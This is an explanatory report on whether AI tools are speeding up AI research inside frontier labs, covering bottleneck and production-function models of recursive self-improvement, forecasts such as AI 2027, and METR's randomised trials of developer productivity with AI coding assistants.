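# Is AI speeding up AI research inside the leading labs? The evidence and how far to trust it

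## What it would mean for AI to speed up AI research

Automated AI research and development (AI R&D) means using AI systems to do the scientific and engineering work of improving AI systems. Frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) already do a good deal of this. Their staff hand programming, experiments and analysis to coding agents, which are AI models that write, run and correct code over many steps with limited human direction. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) found that the labs often use new models in their own research before releasing them.

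In 1964 the computer scientist I. J. Good predicted that the first machine smarter than a person would cause an "intelligence explosion", because such a machine could design a better one. Even with that prediction unsettled, we can ask whether the help that models give today makes the next models arrive sooner. The labs publish impressive figures about code and agent activity, but what we can conclude from them depends on what happens between a researcher's idea and a better model.

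### From an idea to a better model

A lab can improve its models by using more compute, the computing power that trains models and runs experiments. It can also look for methods and data that let a model reach the same performance with less compute, which researchers call algorithmic progress. This search requires experiments, and each experiment involves many tasks.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, lists more than sixty of them in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). It modelled the list on O\*NET, a US database that describes about 1,000 jobs by the tasks and skills they take. The list has six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate.

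Suppose a team suspects that a model would reason better if its training data included more worked solutions to mathematics problems. Someone has to *decide* that this idea deserves a share of the lab's chips ahead of a dozen others. The team then *designs* a fair comparison, say between two small models that differ only in their data, and picks tests that can tell them apart. To *build* the experiment, engineers write the training code and collect or generate the solutions. They *run* it, watching for crashes and keeping thousands of chips working. (Epoch AI's taxonomy also counts keeping the company's public products online as "run", so not everything in it is research in the narrow sense.) Next the team *analyses* the result to check whether the data or a bug made the difference, and whether the gain would survive in a far larger model. Finally, the team *communicates* what it found and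 tries to persuade whoever controls the next big training run.

Most ideas go through this loop several times. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, sketch a typical month at a leading lab. The big training run takes most of the compute, and the research teams share the rest. Each team does about one small training run a week, with smaller warm-up runs in between to debug the code. Ideas that work are tested again in a larger run, and the best end up in the big run. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a similar account, in which ideas that change the whole field arrive years apart, and in between researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again.

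Labs usually split this work between research scientists and research engineers. Scientists mostly decide what to work on and design the experiments, engineers mostly build and run them, and both analyze the results. The split matters because AI has not helped both roles equally. Participants in the July 2025 workshop that led to *When AI Builds AI* saw the most value in using AI for engineering, especially coding. A year later Anthropic reported that its Claude models could match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remained in choosing goals. So a lab might automate nearly all of the building and still be held up by how long it takes to decide what to work on.

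Epoch AI tried to quantify this by rating every task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. A 3 means that AI does large chunks under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and combines the pieces. Epoch AI acknowledges that the ratings are subjective. The list of tasks may prove more useful than the scores because it gives labs a common vocabulary, and OpenAI has since applied it to its logs of what staff ask agents to do.

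### What one can measure along the way

Several steps separate an engineer's first request to an agent from a better model, and each produces something that can be counted. The delays below are rough estimates.

| Step | What one can count | How soon it shows | What else could move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI use | Requests to agents, hours that agents run | Same day | Cheaper tools, pressure from managers |
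| Code and experiments | Merged code (code accepted into the shared codebase), training runs started | Days or weeks | Wordier code, work that nobody would have bothered with before |
| Research findings | Changes that beat the old training method in a test | Weeks or months | More researchers, more compute for experiments |
| Training efficiency | Compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance | Months | Ideas from people, or from rival labs |
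| Model capability | Scores on benchmarks, length of task a model can finish | Only once a new model exists | Bigger training runs, more compute per answer |

If agents write the code for the team with the mathematics data in an afternoon instead of a week, the usage records and code counts rise immediately. But the idea may be bad, in which case the lab benefits from finding out sooner but doesn't get a better model. The idea may also work in a small model and fail in a large one. If it works in both, the gain appears months later in a finished model, combined with the effects of the lab's other changes and a larger budget. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute about half of current AI progress to growth in training compute. A lab that increased its spending on compute faster would therefore get better models faster, even without help from AI.

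Model capability is what matters, but changes in it appear late and have many causes. Activity can be observed sooner but is weak evidence about the models. Epoch AI warns forecasters against the temptation to rely on whatever is easy to count, which it calls "streetlighting", after the joke about the man who looks for his keys under the lamp because the light is better there.

Whether an indicator is early or late depends on what it is compared with. Toner and colleagues class usage inside companies as a trailing indicator and benchmarks as a leading one, because a model has to be able to do a task before anyone can rely on it for that task. But usage still comes before the results of the models' work. The steps also form a loop, since a more capable model becomes the next coding agent, and this loop is why people worry about an explosion.

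### Uplift, progress multiplier and recursive self-improvement

Uplift is easy to confuse with the progress multiplier. *Uplift* is how many times more work a person gets done with AI than without it. The *progress multiplier* is how many times faster AI capabilities or efficiency improve with AI help than they would with the same compute but only human researchers.

An engineer may write code four times faster with an agent while her lab's models improve no faster than before. Her uplift on coding is then 4, and the lab's progress multiplier is 1. Her code may be waiting for free chips or for a colleague to review it, or it may serve experiments that were never going to matter. The slow step that sets the pace of the whole process is the bottleneck, and speeding up any other step does little until someone speeds up that one.

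Kokotajlo and Lifland illustrate the multiplier by comparing two versions of the same lab. The first uses AI in its research, the second has no AI system from after 2024, and neither scales up its compute much. If the second lab would need five weeks to match one week of the first lab's algorithmic progress, the multiplier is 5. Nobody can observe the second lab, so every real estimate of a progress multiplier rests on assumptions about what would have happened without the newer AI.

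Their multiplier covers only software. If half of all progress comes from compute and that half keeps its pace, a software multiplier of 5 raises the overall speed about threefold. Others use a broader measure. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a forecasting question about a "3X acceleration of progress". METR defined the acceleration by growth in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. A claim that the pace of progress has tripled is hard to judge without knowing which measure it uses.

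*Recursive self-improvement* is a stronger notion than either, in which AI systems build better successors, which in turn build better ones, with little human input. Anthropic's definition requires an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and the company says "We are not there yet". Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* quotes the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger as saying that it is already happening "in the broadest sense". In that sense, any lab whose models help write the next model's code qualifies. The narrow sense seems better, because a lab could have a progress multiplier well above 1 for years while people still chose every research direction.

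### A normal technology or a feedback loop

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that AI, like electricity and the internet, will be transformative but slow to take effect. They expect AI methods, applications and adoption to advance on different timescales, with the large economic effects taking decades. They hardly discuss recursive self-improvement in the essay, and explain why in a later guide on their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They argue that the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie largely outside the AI systems, so better technical design cannot remove them. One such obstacle directly affects research. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (Cotra and Narayanan), the forecaster Ajeya Cotra summarises Narayanan's point that developers of a self-driving car or a booking agent have to wait for it to fail in real conditions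 before they can learn from the failures, and that the public may not want to be test subjects.

When the other camp asked them to describe 2027, the two replied that it would look much like 2025. Inside a lab, their view fits a pattern in which agents take over more and more of the engineering while people keep the parts that are hard to specify clearly. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research? (2026)* reports a small example, in which agents finished all the engineering for two unpublished studies but made no substantial progress on the research questions. The two write in the guide that they expect slow effects on society even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, and that a new breakthrough should not make anyone doubt their framework. A high progress multiplier would count against some of what they say about research, notably their judgement in 2025 that the field was nowhere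 near recursive self-improvement, but it would not undermine most of their argument about society.

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe nearly the opposite in *AI 2027*, a scenario about a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose agents automate most of its research by the middle of 2027 and make it progress ten times faster. In the accompanying forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that software has the tightest feedback loop, since a lab can use an improved algorithm almost at once, whereas a better chip takes a long time to mass-produce. They expect AI to master coding before the choice of experiments, because it is easier to check whether code works than whether an idea was worth testing. They estimate that AI will multiply the pace of progress by 5 when it matches the best human coder but works much faster, by 25 when it matches the best human researcher but works much faster,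 and by 250 when it is vastly better than any researcher.

Even these forecasters expect bottlenecks to limit the speedup. In their model, making coding about a hundred times faster makes progress only about five times faster. They also say that the forecast relies on intuitive judgement. Their median estimate of the gap between the superhuman coder and an AI far better than people at every cognitive task is about a year, but their 80% range for when the second will arrive runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100. They published a revised model in December 2025.

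If they are right, algorithmic progress should speed up soon after coding is largely automatic, even if growth in compute does not, and should keep speeding up as models take over the choice of experiments. Much of this could happen out of public view. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts the scenario, in which AI advances in relative isolation inside a laboratory, with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that it advances through repeated contact with real users.

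### Why experts read the same evidence differently

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, brought people from both camps together for a day and a half in July 2025. Participants included Kapoor and Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In their report on the meeting, Toner and colleagues write that participants easily talked past one another because they pictured automation differently.

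The report describes four such scenarios. In the "explosion", AI takes on a growing share of the work, and the productivity gain rises from perhaps 20% to tenfold, a hundredfold and then a thousandfold as faster progress clears each obstacle. The "fizzle" starts the same way, but the research yields too little for the effort and compute it takes, and capabilities level off early. The third scenario draws on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that speeding up one part of a system has limited benefit. Models write the code and run the experiments, but people still have to come up with new research programmes, so overall progress stays at a manageable pace. In the "expanding pie", progress may be very fast, but researchers keep finding that the next advance needs a new kind of contribution that AI cannot yet make.

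A lab whose staff are 20% more productive fits all four, as does a lab where the share of automated tasks rises every quarter. Someone who expects an explosion thinks that rise will help automate the remaining tasks. A sceptic replies that the first tasks to be automated were the ones that are easy to describe and grade, so quick success with them only means reaching the next obstacle sooner. Failures are just as open to interpretation. At the time of the workshop, models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, which one side could take as a sign of limited general intelligence and the other as a flaw in the surrounding software that better tools would soon fix. And when no bottleneck has appeared, it is hard to know whether none exists or whether it has yet to slow progress.

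Toner and colleagues conclude that new data may not settle the dispute in advance. That seems right about whether AI research ends in superintelligence. But data can answer questions about the present, such as whether training efficiency is improving faster than it used to and whether researchers keep having to take on new kinds of work as agents absorb the old. The difficulty is partly that outsiders depend almost entirely on what the companies volunteer, and Toner and colleagues note that companies may choose what to share with investors in mind.

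The report also cautions that direct evidence about AI's ability to do the highest-level research tasks may not appear until shortly before full automation. It arranges the tasks of AI research as a ladder, with software and hardware engineering at the bottom, then conducting experiments, then coming up with ideas, and strategy and leadership at the top. When the report was written, its authors knew of no benchmarks for the upper two rungs. They suggest watching how quickly models climb from one rung to the next, which could provide evidence earlier.

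## From faster researchers to faster progress

Amdahl's law puts a number on how far a bottleneck holds back the whole. For an engineer who writes code faster but still reads results, plans experiments and sits in meetings at the old pace, it gives:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of her original working time spent on coding, s is how many times faster the coding has become, and S is the speedup of the whole job. Suppose coding took 60% of the time and agents make it 8 times faster. Out of every 100 hours, the 60 hours of coding shrink to 7.5 and the other 40 stay the same, so the job takes 47.5 hours and goes about 2.1 times faster. Even if coding took no time, the other 40 hours would cap the speedup at 2.5. Better coding agents could therefore raise the speedup from 2.1 to at most 2.5, whereas halving the other 40 hours would raise it to about 3.6.

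The share p must be measured before the speedup. Someone who timed the engineer afterwards would find that coding took only 16% of her hours, and might wrongly conclude that it had never been a large part of her work.

### The code review bottleneck

At Anthropic, human code review became the new bottleneck once engineers were merging about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company calls this a signature of Amdahl's law. It reports a similar problem outside engineering, where staff using capable models now produce far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

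Anthropic also uses AI on the slow step. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. As AI takes over parts of the slow step, p rises, and so does the ceiling in Amdahl's law.

The law also assumes that the mix of work stays the same. But when code takes less effort to write, researchers write more of it, including tools and checks they would once have skipped, and some of that code saves effort elsewhere. Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, allows for this by treating code and everything else a researcher does as two inputs to her output. The estimated uplift then depends on how much code matters and on whether more code makes the other work more or less valuable.

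### Adding compute

If agents made everyone at a lab four times as productive overnight, the lab would still have the same chips for its experiments. A researcher with time to spare might design a better experiment that needs fewer chips, or she might just wait for chips to become available.

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output. A common choice has a constant elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. With equal weights it is:

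R = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

R is research output, L is effective research labour and K is compute for experiments. Start all three at 1 and let L rise to 4. If σ is 1, the formula reduces to the square root of L × K, so output doubles. More labour always helps, though each further doubling adds only about 41%. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and output is 1 / (½ × ¼ + ½), which is 1.6. Unlimited labour would remove only the first term in the brackets, so output gets ever closer to doubling and never does. (This is Amdahl's formula again, with p equal to one half.)

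| Elasticity (σ) | Output with four times the labour | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 1.9 | 32 |
| 1 | 2 | None |
| 2.58 | 2.3 | None |

The row for 0.83 matches an example from Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent AIs speeds up software progress by a factor of only about 30. For a fourfold gain in labour, the elasticity makes a modest difference unless it is close to zero, but for a lab with millions of AI researchers it makes an enormous one. Two people could therefore agree on how much AI helps today and still disagree completely about an intelligence explosion.

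The equal weights are an assumption too. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that if a lab spends efficiently, each input's weight equals its share of spending. They cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. With a weight of one third and an elasticity of 1, four times the labour gives about 1.6 times the output instead of 2.

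If every researcher in the lab matched the engineer's eightfold gain, labour would be 2.1 times as productive. With equal weights and an elasticity of 1, research output would rise about 1.45 times. If software again drives half of AI progress, as Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* also assumes, overall progress would at first be about 1.2 times as fast. These inputs are illustrative.

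### Estimates of the elasticity

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the main attempt to measure σ for AI research. It covers OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to salaries. If a lab responds to cheaper compute by using far more of it per employee, compute and labor are good substitutes. This approach gave an estimated elasticity of 2.58.

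They then made one change, replacing raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab could run, because useful experiments may have to grow as frontier models do. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

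The same data thus support nearly opposite conclusions, and the data are weak. There are only 27 observations, one per lab per year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that if the ratio changed much over time, both estimates could be wrong, the second badly. Calculating compute prices differently also lowered the first estimate to 0.89, moving it from the range for substitutes to the range for complements.

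Nobody has a good estimate of how well research tasks substitute for one another inside a frontier lab, so modellers who need this elasticity tend to borrow a figure. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) takes 0.61 from an Epoch AI model of automation, with a range from 0 to 0.83. That figure is based partly on studies of capital and labour in the wider economy.

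### Ideas get harder to find

More research output does not bring a proportional gain in progress for ever. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains the standard model, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

Rate of improvement = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, such as how efficiently a lab can train a model. L is the amount of research, and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β is above zero because people find the easy ideas first. Tadepalli's examples include removing duplicated text from training data and finding the right balance between model size and data, each of which a lab can gain from only once.

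A one-time gain from AI therefore speeds up progress only for a while, which makes the speedup harder to detect. Suppose a lab's research effort and training efficiency both triple every year, and agents double its research effort once, on top of that trend. If we ignore duplication, progress at first goes twice as fast. After six months it is about 40% faster than the old pace, and after a year about 20% faster, because the lab has already used up ideas it would otherwise have reached later. The lab ends up seven to eight months ahead of where it would have been, and its lead stops growing. For progress to stay faster, AI has to keep getting more useful.

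Agents may also run out of ideas sooner than people do. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that helps pick apples but can only reach the low ones. If so, a burst of easy improvements would be weak evidence of how fast the rest will come.

The ratio λ/β, called r, measures the returns to research. When r is 1, doubling the total research done so far doubles efficiency. If AI did all the research, doubling its efficiency would double the number of AI researchers that the same chips could run, which is just enough for the next doubling to take as long as the last. Progress would speed up if r were above 1 and slow down if it were below 1.

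In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report central estimates of r from 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI. They calculate that if r stayed that high after full automation and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times faster in about a year and a half. But two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1, one as low as 0.38. The estimates also come from years when compute was growing quickly, so they may attribute gains from more chips to better ideas. Most estimates, however, leave out improvements made after a model's first stage of training, which biases them downward.

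### When the loop sustains itself

Labs have not automated all of their research, so a condition for the present has to cover partial help. Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the lab stopped adding staff and compute. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration, and it requires the product of three quantities to exceed 1:

- the return to research, meaning the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort
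- the proportional rise in research effort when models become more capable
- the rise in capability when algorithms become more efficient

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI estimates from results on many benchmarks. They put the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. Judging from past models, a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 ECI points, which makes the last quantity 6.5. The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra ECI point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

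Cunningham and colleagues assess how close labs are to meeting the condition by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. At the start of that period, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. By 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at a factor of about 4. That averages to a gain of about 9% per point, well short of the 15% required. To meet the condition, uplift would have had to rise roughly tenfold over the 16 points.

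Even 9% is probably too high. The authors think staff overestimated their uplift, and research depends on more than labour. If four times the labour gives twice the research output, as in the moderate case above, the gain is closer to 4% per point. But an average over 16 points hides any recent rise, and the authors expect each new point to be worth more than the last.

The threshold is uncertain as well. The paper lists one estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, which a 9% gain would exceed. So the conclusion that the loop is too weak depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress, which outsiders cannot observe well.

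Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), two of the paper's nine authors, call its calibration "very loose" in a METR note also titled *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They see the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress as the most uncertain link, and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress substantially. In this model, if staff and compute for research keep growing at their usual rates, a loop of strength x multiplies the long-run pace of algorithmic progress by 1/(1 − x). A gain of 9% per point gives a strength of about 0.56, which would more than double the pace. A gain of 4% gives a strength of about 0.28, which would raise the pace by about 40%. A lab could therefore have a progress multiplier of 2 without heading for an explosion.

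Tadepalli splits the condition differently, into the share of research tasks that AI can do and its efficiency, meaning how much work it does per chip on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit progress, while if only the share grows, the lab has to spread the same AI labour over more tasks. The returns on each have to exceed 1, and Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for the share of tasks but only 1.07 for efficiency. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations, a figure Tadepalli warns against reading as a probability. The rate of efficiency progress accounted for more of the uncertainty than all the other inputs together. The model leaves out limits on compute for experiments and training, so it cannot show whether those limits would stop an explosion.

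### Would compute hold research back?

One argument that limited compute would hold back progress is that some of the most valuable methods show their worth only at scale. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind current language models, which brings large gains with a lot of compute but relatively small gains with little. If labs have to test ideas at close to the size of their largest models, a million AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips.

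One reply is that labs can rely more on small experiments. Researchers already use results from small models to predict how larger ones will perform, and AI may improve these predictions. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed ability to extrapolate does not change the condition for an explosion. If a lab can learn what it needs from runs a thousandth of the full size, it can run a thousand times as many, but that is a one-off gain. To escape the bottleneck, the lab would have to keep getting better at extrapolating.

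Another reply is that AI could choose experiments better, avoiding those that were never going to work. A moderate speedup from this seems plausible, since even good researchers run many experiments that lead nowhere. It is unclear how far this can go, because a lab that has cut out the avoidable failures still has to test the ideas that nobody can judge in advance.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* adds that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so the same chips can do more research. This helps if experiments stay the same size relative to today's models. It helps much less if they have to keep up with the frontier, because better algorithms stretch the compute for the big training run and for experiments by the same proportion, so the lab can run no more near-frontier experiments than before.

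There is some historical evidence against a hard limit. A commenter on Davidson's post estimates that compute for AI experiments has varied by about eight orders of magnitude over 13 years, against three or four for human labour. If the two were poor substitutes, one of them should have become nearly useless without more of the other, yet labs still pay heavily for both. The counterargument is again that only near-frontier experiments count, and their number has changed far less. The commenter also imagines a lab whose researchers think ten times more slowly. That lab would surely fall behind, and it would be a strange coincidence if speed stopped mattering at exactly the level of today's staff. This is a good reason to think faster research labour is worth something, but it doesn't show whether the gains would run out at three times the current pace or at thirty.

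Time is a separate constraint from the number of chips. Ord shows that progress cannot become infinite in a finite time unless successive cycles of the feedback loop get rapidly shorter. Large training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, and making researchers faster does not by itself shorten those runs. A lab might get around this by repeatedly improving one model after its main training run, but nobody knows how much progress that would allow.

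In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill argue that the existing evidence is weaker than most people realise. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs should randomly give some teams more labour and others more compute, then compare how much progress each makes, though they concede that this would be expensive. A cheaper version would use AI agents as the extra labour, and the cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much more they could achieve with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

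## Controlled experiments: the 2025 trial that found a slowdown, and its successors

Randomised experiments on whole research teams have so far only been proposed, but several groups have run smaller ones on individual programmers. When AI help is assigned at random, the work done with it and the work done without it are otherwise alike on average, so a difference in speed comes either from the AI or from chance.

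In the best-known of these trials, experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish their tasks when they could use AI than when they could not, a result almost nobody expected. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, which METR ran with 16 programmers between February and June 2025.

### How METR ran the trial

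All 16 developers worked on open-source software, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. Each worked in a repository (a project's shared collection of code) that they already knew well, having contributed to it for an average of five years and made an average of 1,500 changes. The repositories averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict quality standards. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

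Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and split any that would take more than about two hours. They then forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. After the forecasts, METR flipped a simulated coin for each task to decide whether AI was allowed. The developers finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with AI forbidden. When AI was allowed, they could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI chat and agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet as the model.

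METR randomised tasks rather than people, so each developer served as their own comparison. Fixing the tasks before randomising them also avoided a common problem with counting output. AI can raise the number of lines or code changes without more work getting done, because it writes wordier code or people split one change into several. The time needed to finish a predefined task is much harder to distort.

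Developers submitted their code after finishing each task, usually for another contributor to review, and made any corrections the reviewer asked for. The measured time includes those corrections. Developers reported their own times, so METR checked them against screen recordings. On the tasks with suitable recordings, the slowdown was 25% based on recording length and 24% based on the times developers reported.

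### Estimating the effect

A plain comparison of average times would have put the slowdown at 34%. But by chance the tasks with AI allowed were slightly harder. Developers had expected them to take 116 minutes without AI, against 106 minutes for the others. To correct for this, Becker and colleagues estimated the effect with a regression:

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε

T is the time a task took, and F is the developer's forecast of how long it would take without AI. AI is 1 if the coin flip allowed the developer to use AI and 0 if not. ε covers everything else that made a task quicker or slower than expected. Logarithms turn ratios into differences, so β captures a proportional effect and a few very long tasks have less influence on the estimate. The proportional change in time is e^β − 1. The estimated β is about 0.17, which means tasks took about 19% longer when AI was allowed, with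 a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

These percentages are changes in the time a task takes. Uplift is work done per hour, so a task that takes 19% longer corresponds to an uplift of 1/1.19, or about 0.84.

| Who or what | Change in time with AI | Implied uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 1.64 |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% | 1.61 |
| Developers' forecast beforehand | −24% | 1.32 |
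| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% | 1.25 |
| Measured effect | +19% | 0.84 |

Even after taking part in the trial, then, the developers overestimated their uplift by a factor of about 1.5.

The participants' forecasts of how long tasks would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. They could also roughly rank tasks by how useful AI would be, though they were wrong about its overall effect. AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they had predicted the largest savings, and the slowdown grew as their predicted savings shrank.

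### Why AI might have slowed them down

Nobody had to use AI, so developers who noticed that it was wasting their time could have stopped using it. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown, using surveys, interviews and 143 hours of hand-labelled screen recordings. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and no clear evidence either way for the other ten. They warn that the trial was too small to test any single explanation properly.

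The first of the five is the overestimate, since people who believe a tool saves them a fifth of their time have no reason to stop using it. Another is how well developers knew the code. The slowdown was larger on tasks they rated as familiar and on tasks they could do from memory. AI was more useful when they lacked the relevant knowledge. One developer who had never worked with Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when someone saves changes to a project) thought the task would have taken three more hours without AI.

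The size of the repositories and the unwritten knowledge behind them also seem to have contributed to the slowdown. A maintainer may know that one odd-looking line has to stay because old data depends on it. The model lacked such knowledge, and developers found it hard to explain in a prompt. Some said the AI edited the wrong place, or made strange changes elsewhere that they had to find and remove.

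The last of the five is unreliable output. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Three quarters of them said they read every line it wrote, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. In recordings of tasks where AI was allowed, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and about 4% waiting for it. They spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but this didn't make up for the time spent prompting, waiting and checking.

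A preliminary test by METR helps explain how the same models could do well on benchmarks. Working alone on several of these repositories, agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a change correctly, but they usually left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules. A maintainer would notice these problems, but an automatic test of whether the code works would miss most of them. In a similar result from March 2026, METR's *Notes* report that maintainers would have rejected about half of the agent-written changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark.

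The evidence did not support some simpler explanations for the slowdown. Developers mostly used the best models of the time, and METR found only three cases of forbidden AI use in 54 recordings. The slowdown was still 21% among developers who completed every task they had committed to.

### Objections to the trial

The trial had only sixteen developers, but the analysis compares 246 tasks, and several other ways of estimating the effect gave similar results. About three quarters of the developers also appeared slower with AI. However, a method that allows for chance in the choice of developers as well as tasks gives a somewhat wider interval, and the lower end of the published interval is already a slowdown of only 2%. The evidence that AI slowed these developers at all is therefore fairly weak. There is much stronger evidence that it did not save them 20% of their time, because a saving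 that large lies far outside the interval. The developers were also volunteers whom METR had screened for experience, so we can infer little from the interval about programmers in general.

Another objection is that the developers didn't know how to use the tools. Nearly all of them had used chatbots, but only 44% had used Cursor. METR trained them and sent them tips during the trial. Developers who had used Cursor before saw a similar slowdown, and leaving out each developer's first eight tasks with AI barely changed the result.

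The only developer who reported more than 50 hours of Cursor experience was about 25% faster with AI, which seemed to support the objection. After publication, a second developer, who had been slower with AI, told METR that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. Including his tasks brings the estimate for highly experienced users to about zero, so the evidence on long practice comes from two people with opposite results.

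The tasks were also smaller and narrower than the developers' usual work, and they left out design discussions and reviews of other people's code. Becker and colleagues don't know which way this biases the result, since short, well-defined tasks suit AI but also suit an expert who knows the code. The slowdown may also have come from developers using AI to do more within each task. They wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast work when AI was allowed, though that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.16). But developers who said AI had led them to expand their tasks slowed down less than the others, which is the opposite of what we would expect if extra work had caused the slowdown.

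The paper also has a table of conclusions that the trial doesn't support, such as that AI fails to help most developers, or that later models would fail to help those it studied. METR thought AI might well save a lot of time on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

Another concern was that heavy users of AI might refuse to join a study that barred them from using it for half of their work. Nobody raised this during recruitment, but one participant said afterwards that he would probably not take part again for that reason. This became the main problem in the next trial.

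### The 2026 update

METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. Some of the new developers came from smaller, less mature projects. METR again randomised individual tasks, but cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) published the results, and the reasons not to rely on them, in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

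| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Implied uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Follow-up, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

The signs are easy to misread because METR writes "speedup of -18%" to mean 18% less time. In the follow-up, the estimate for the original developers went from a slowdown to a speedup of about the same size, but *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the field, states that their result was essentially unchanged.

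Both new intervals include zero, so neither group on its own shows a clear gain. The change among the returning developers is suggestive, but the ten who came back may differ from the six who didn't. METR thinks AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, partly because participants said so in interviews. It calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

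### Why the method broke down

By late 2025, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, which affected both who took part in the study and what they worked on. More developers than before said they would not want to do half of their work without AI, and METR believes that the lower pay made recruitment harder still. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them unaided.

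Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours without AI, and that AI would save 10% of the time on seven of them and 70% on the other three. Using AI on all ten would cut her total from 40 hours to 28.8, a saving of 28%. If she keeps the last three out of the trial, METR randomises only the first seven and measures a saving of 10%. That is a valid estimate for those seven tasks, but it understates the saving across all ten.

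Selection among developers also makes AI look less helpful than it is. If those who gain most from AI stay away, the average gain among the rest is too low.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks after learning that they couldn't use AI on them, and one developer finished none of these tasks. If developers abandon the hardest ones, the average time for the remaining no-AI tasks falls, and AI again seems less useful. The regression corrects for this only if the developers had forecast that the abandoned tasks would be hard.

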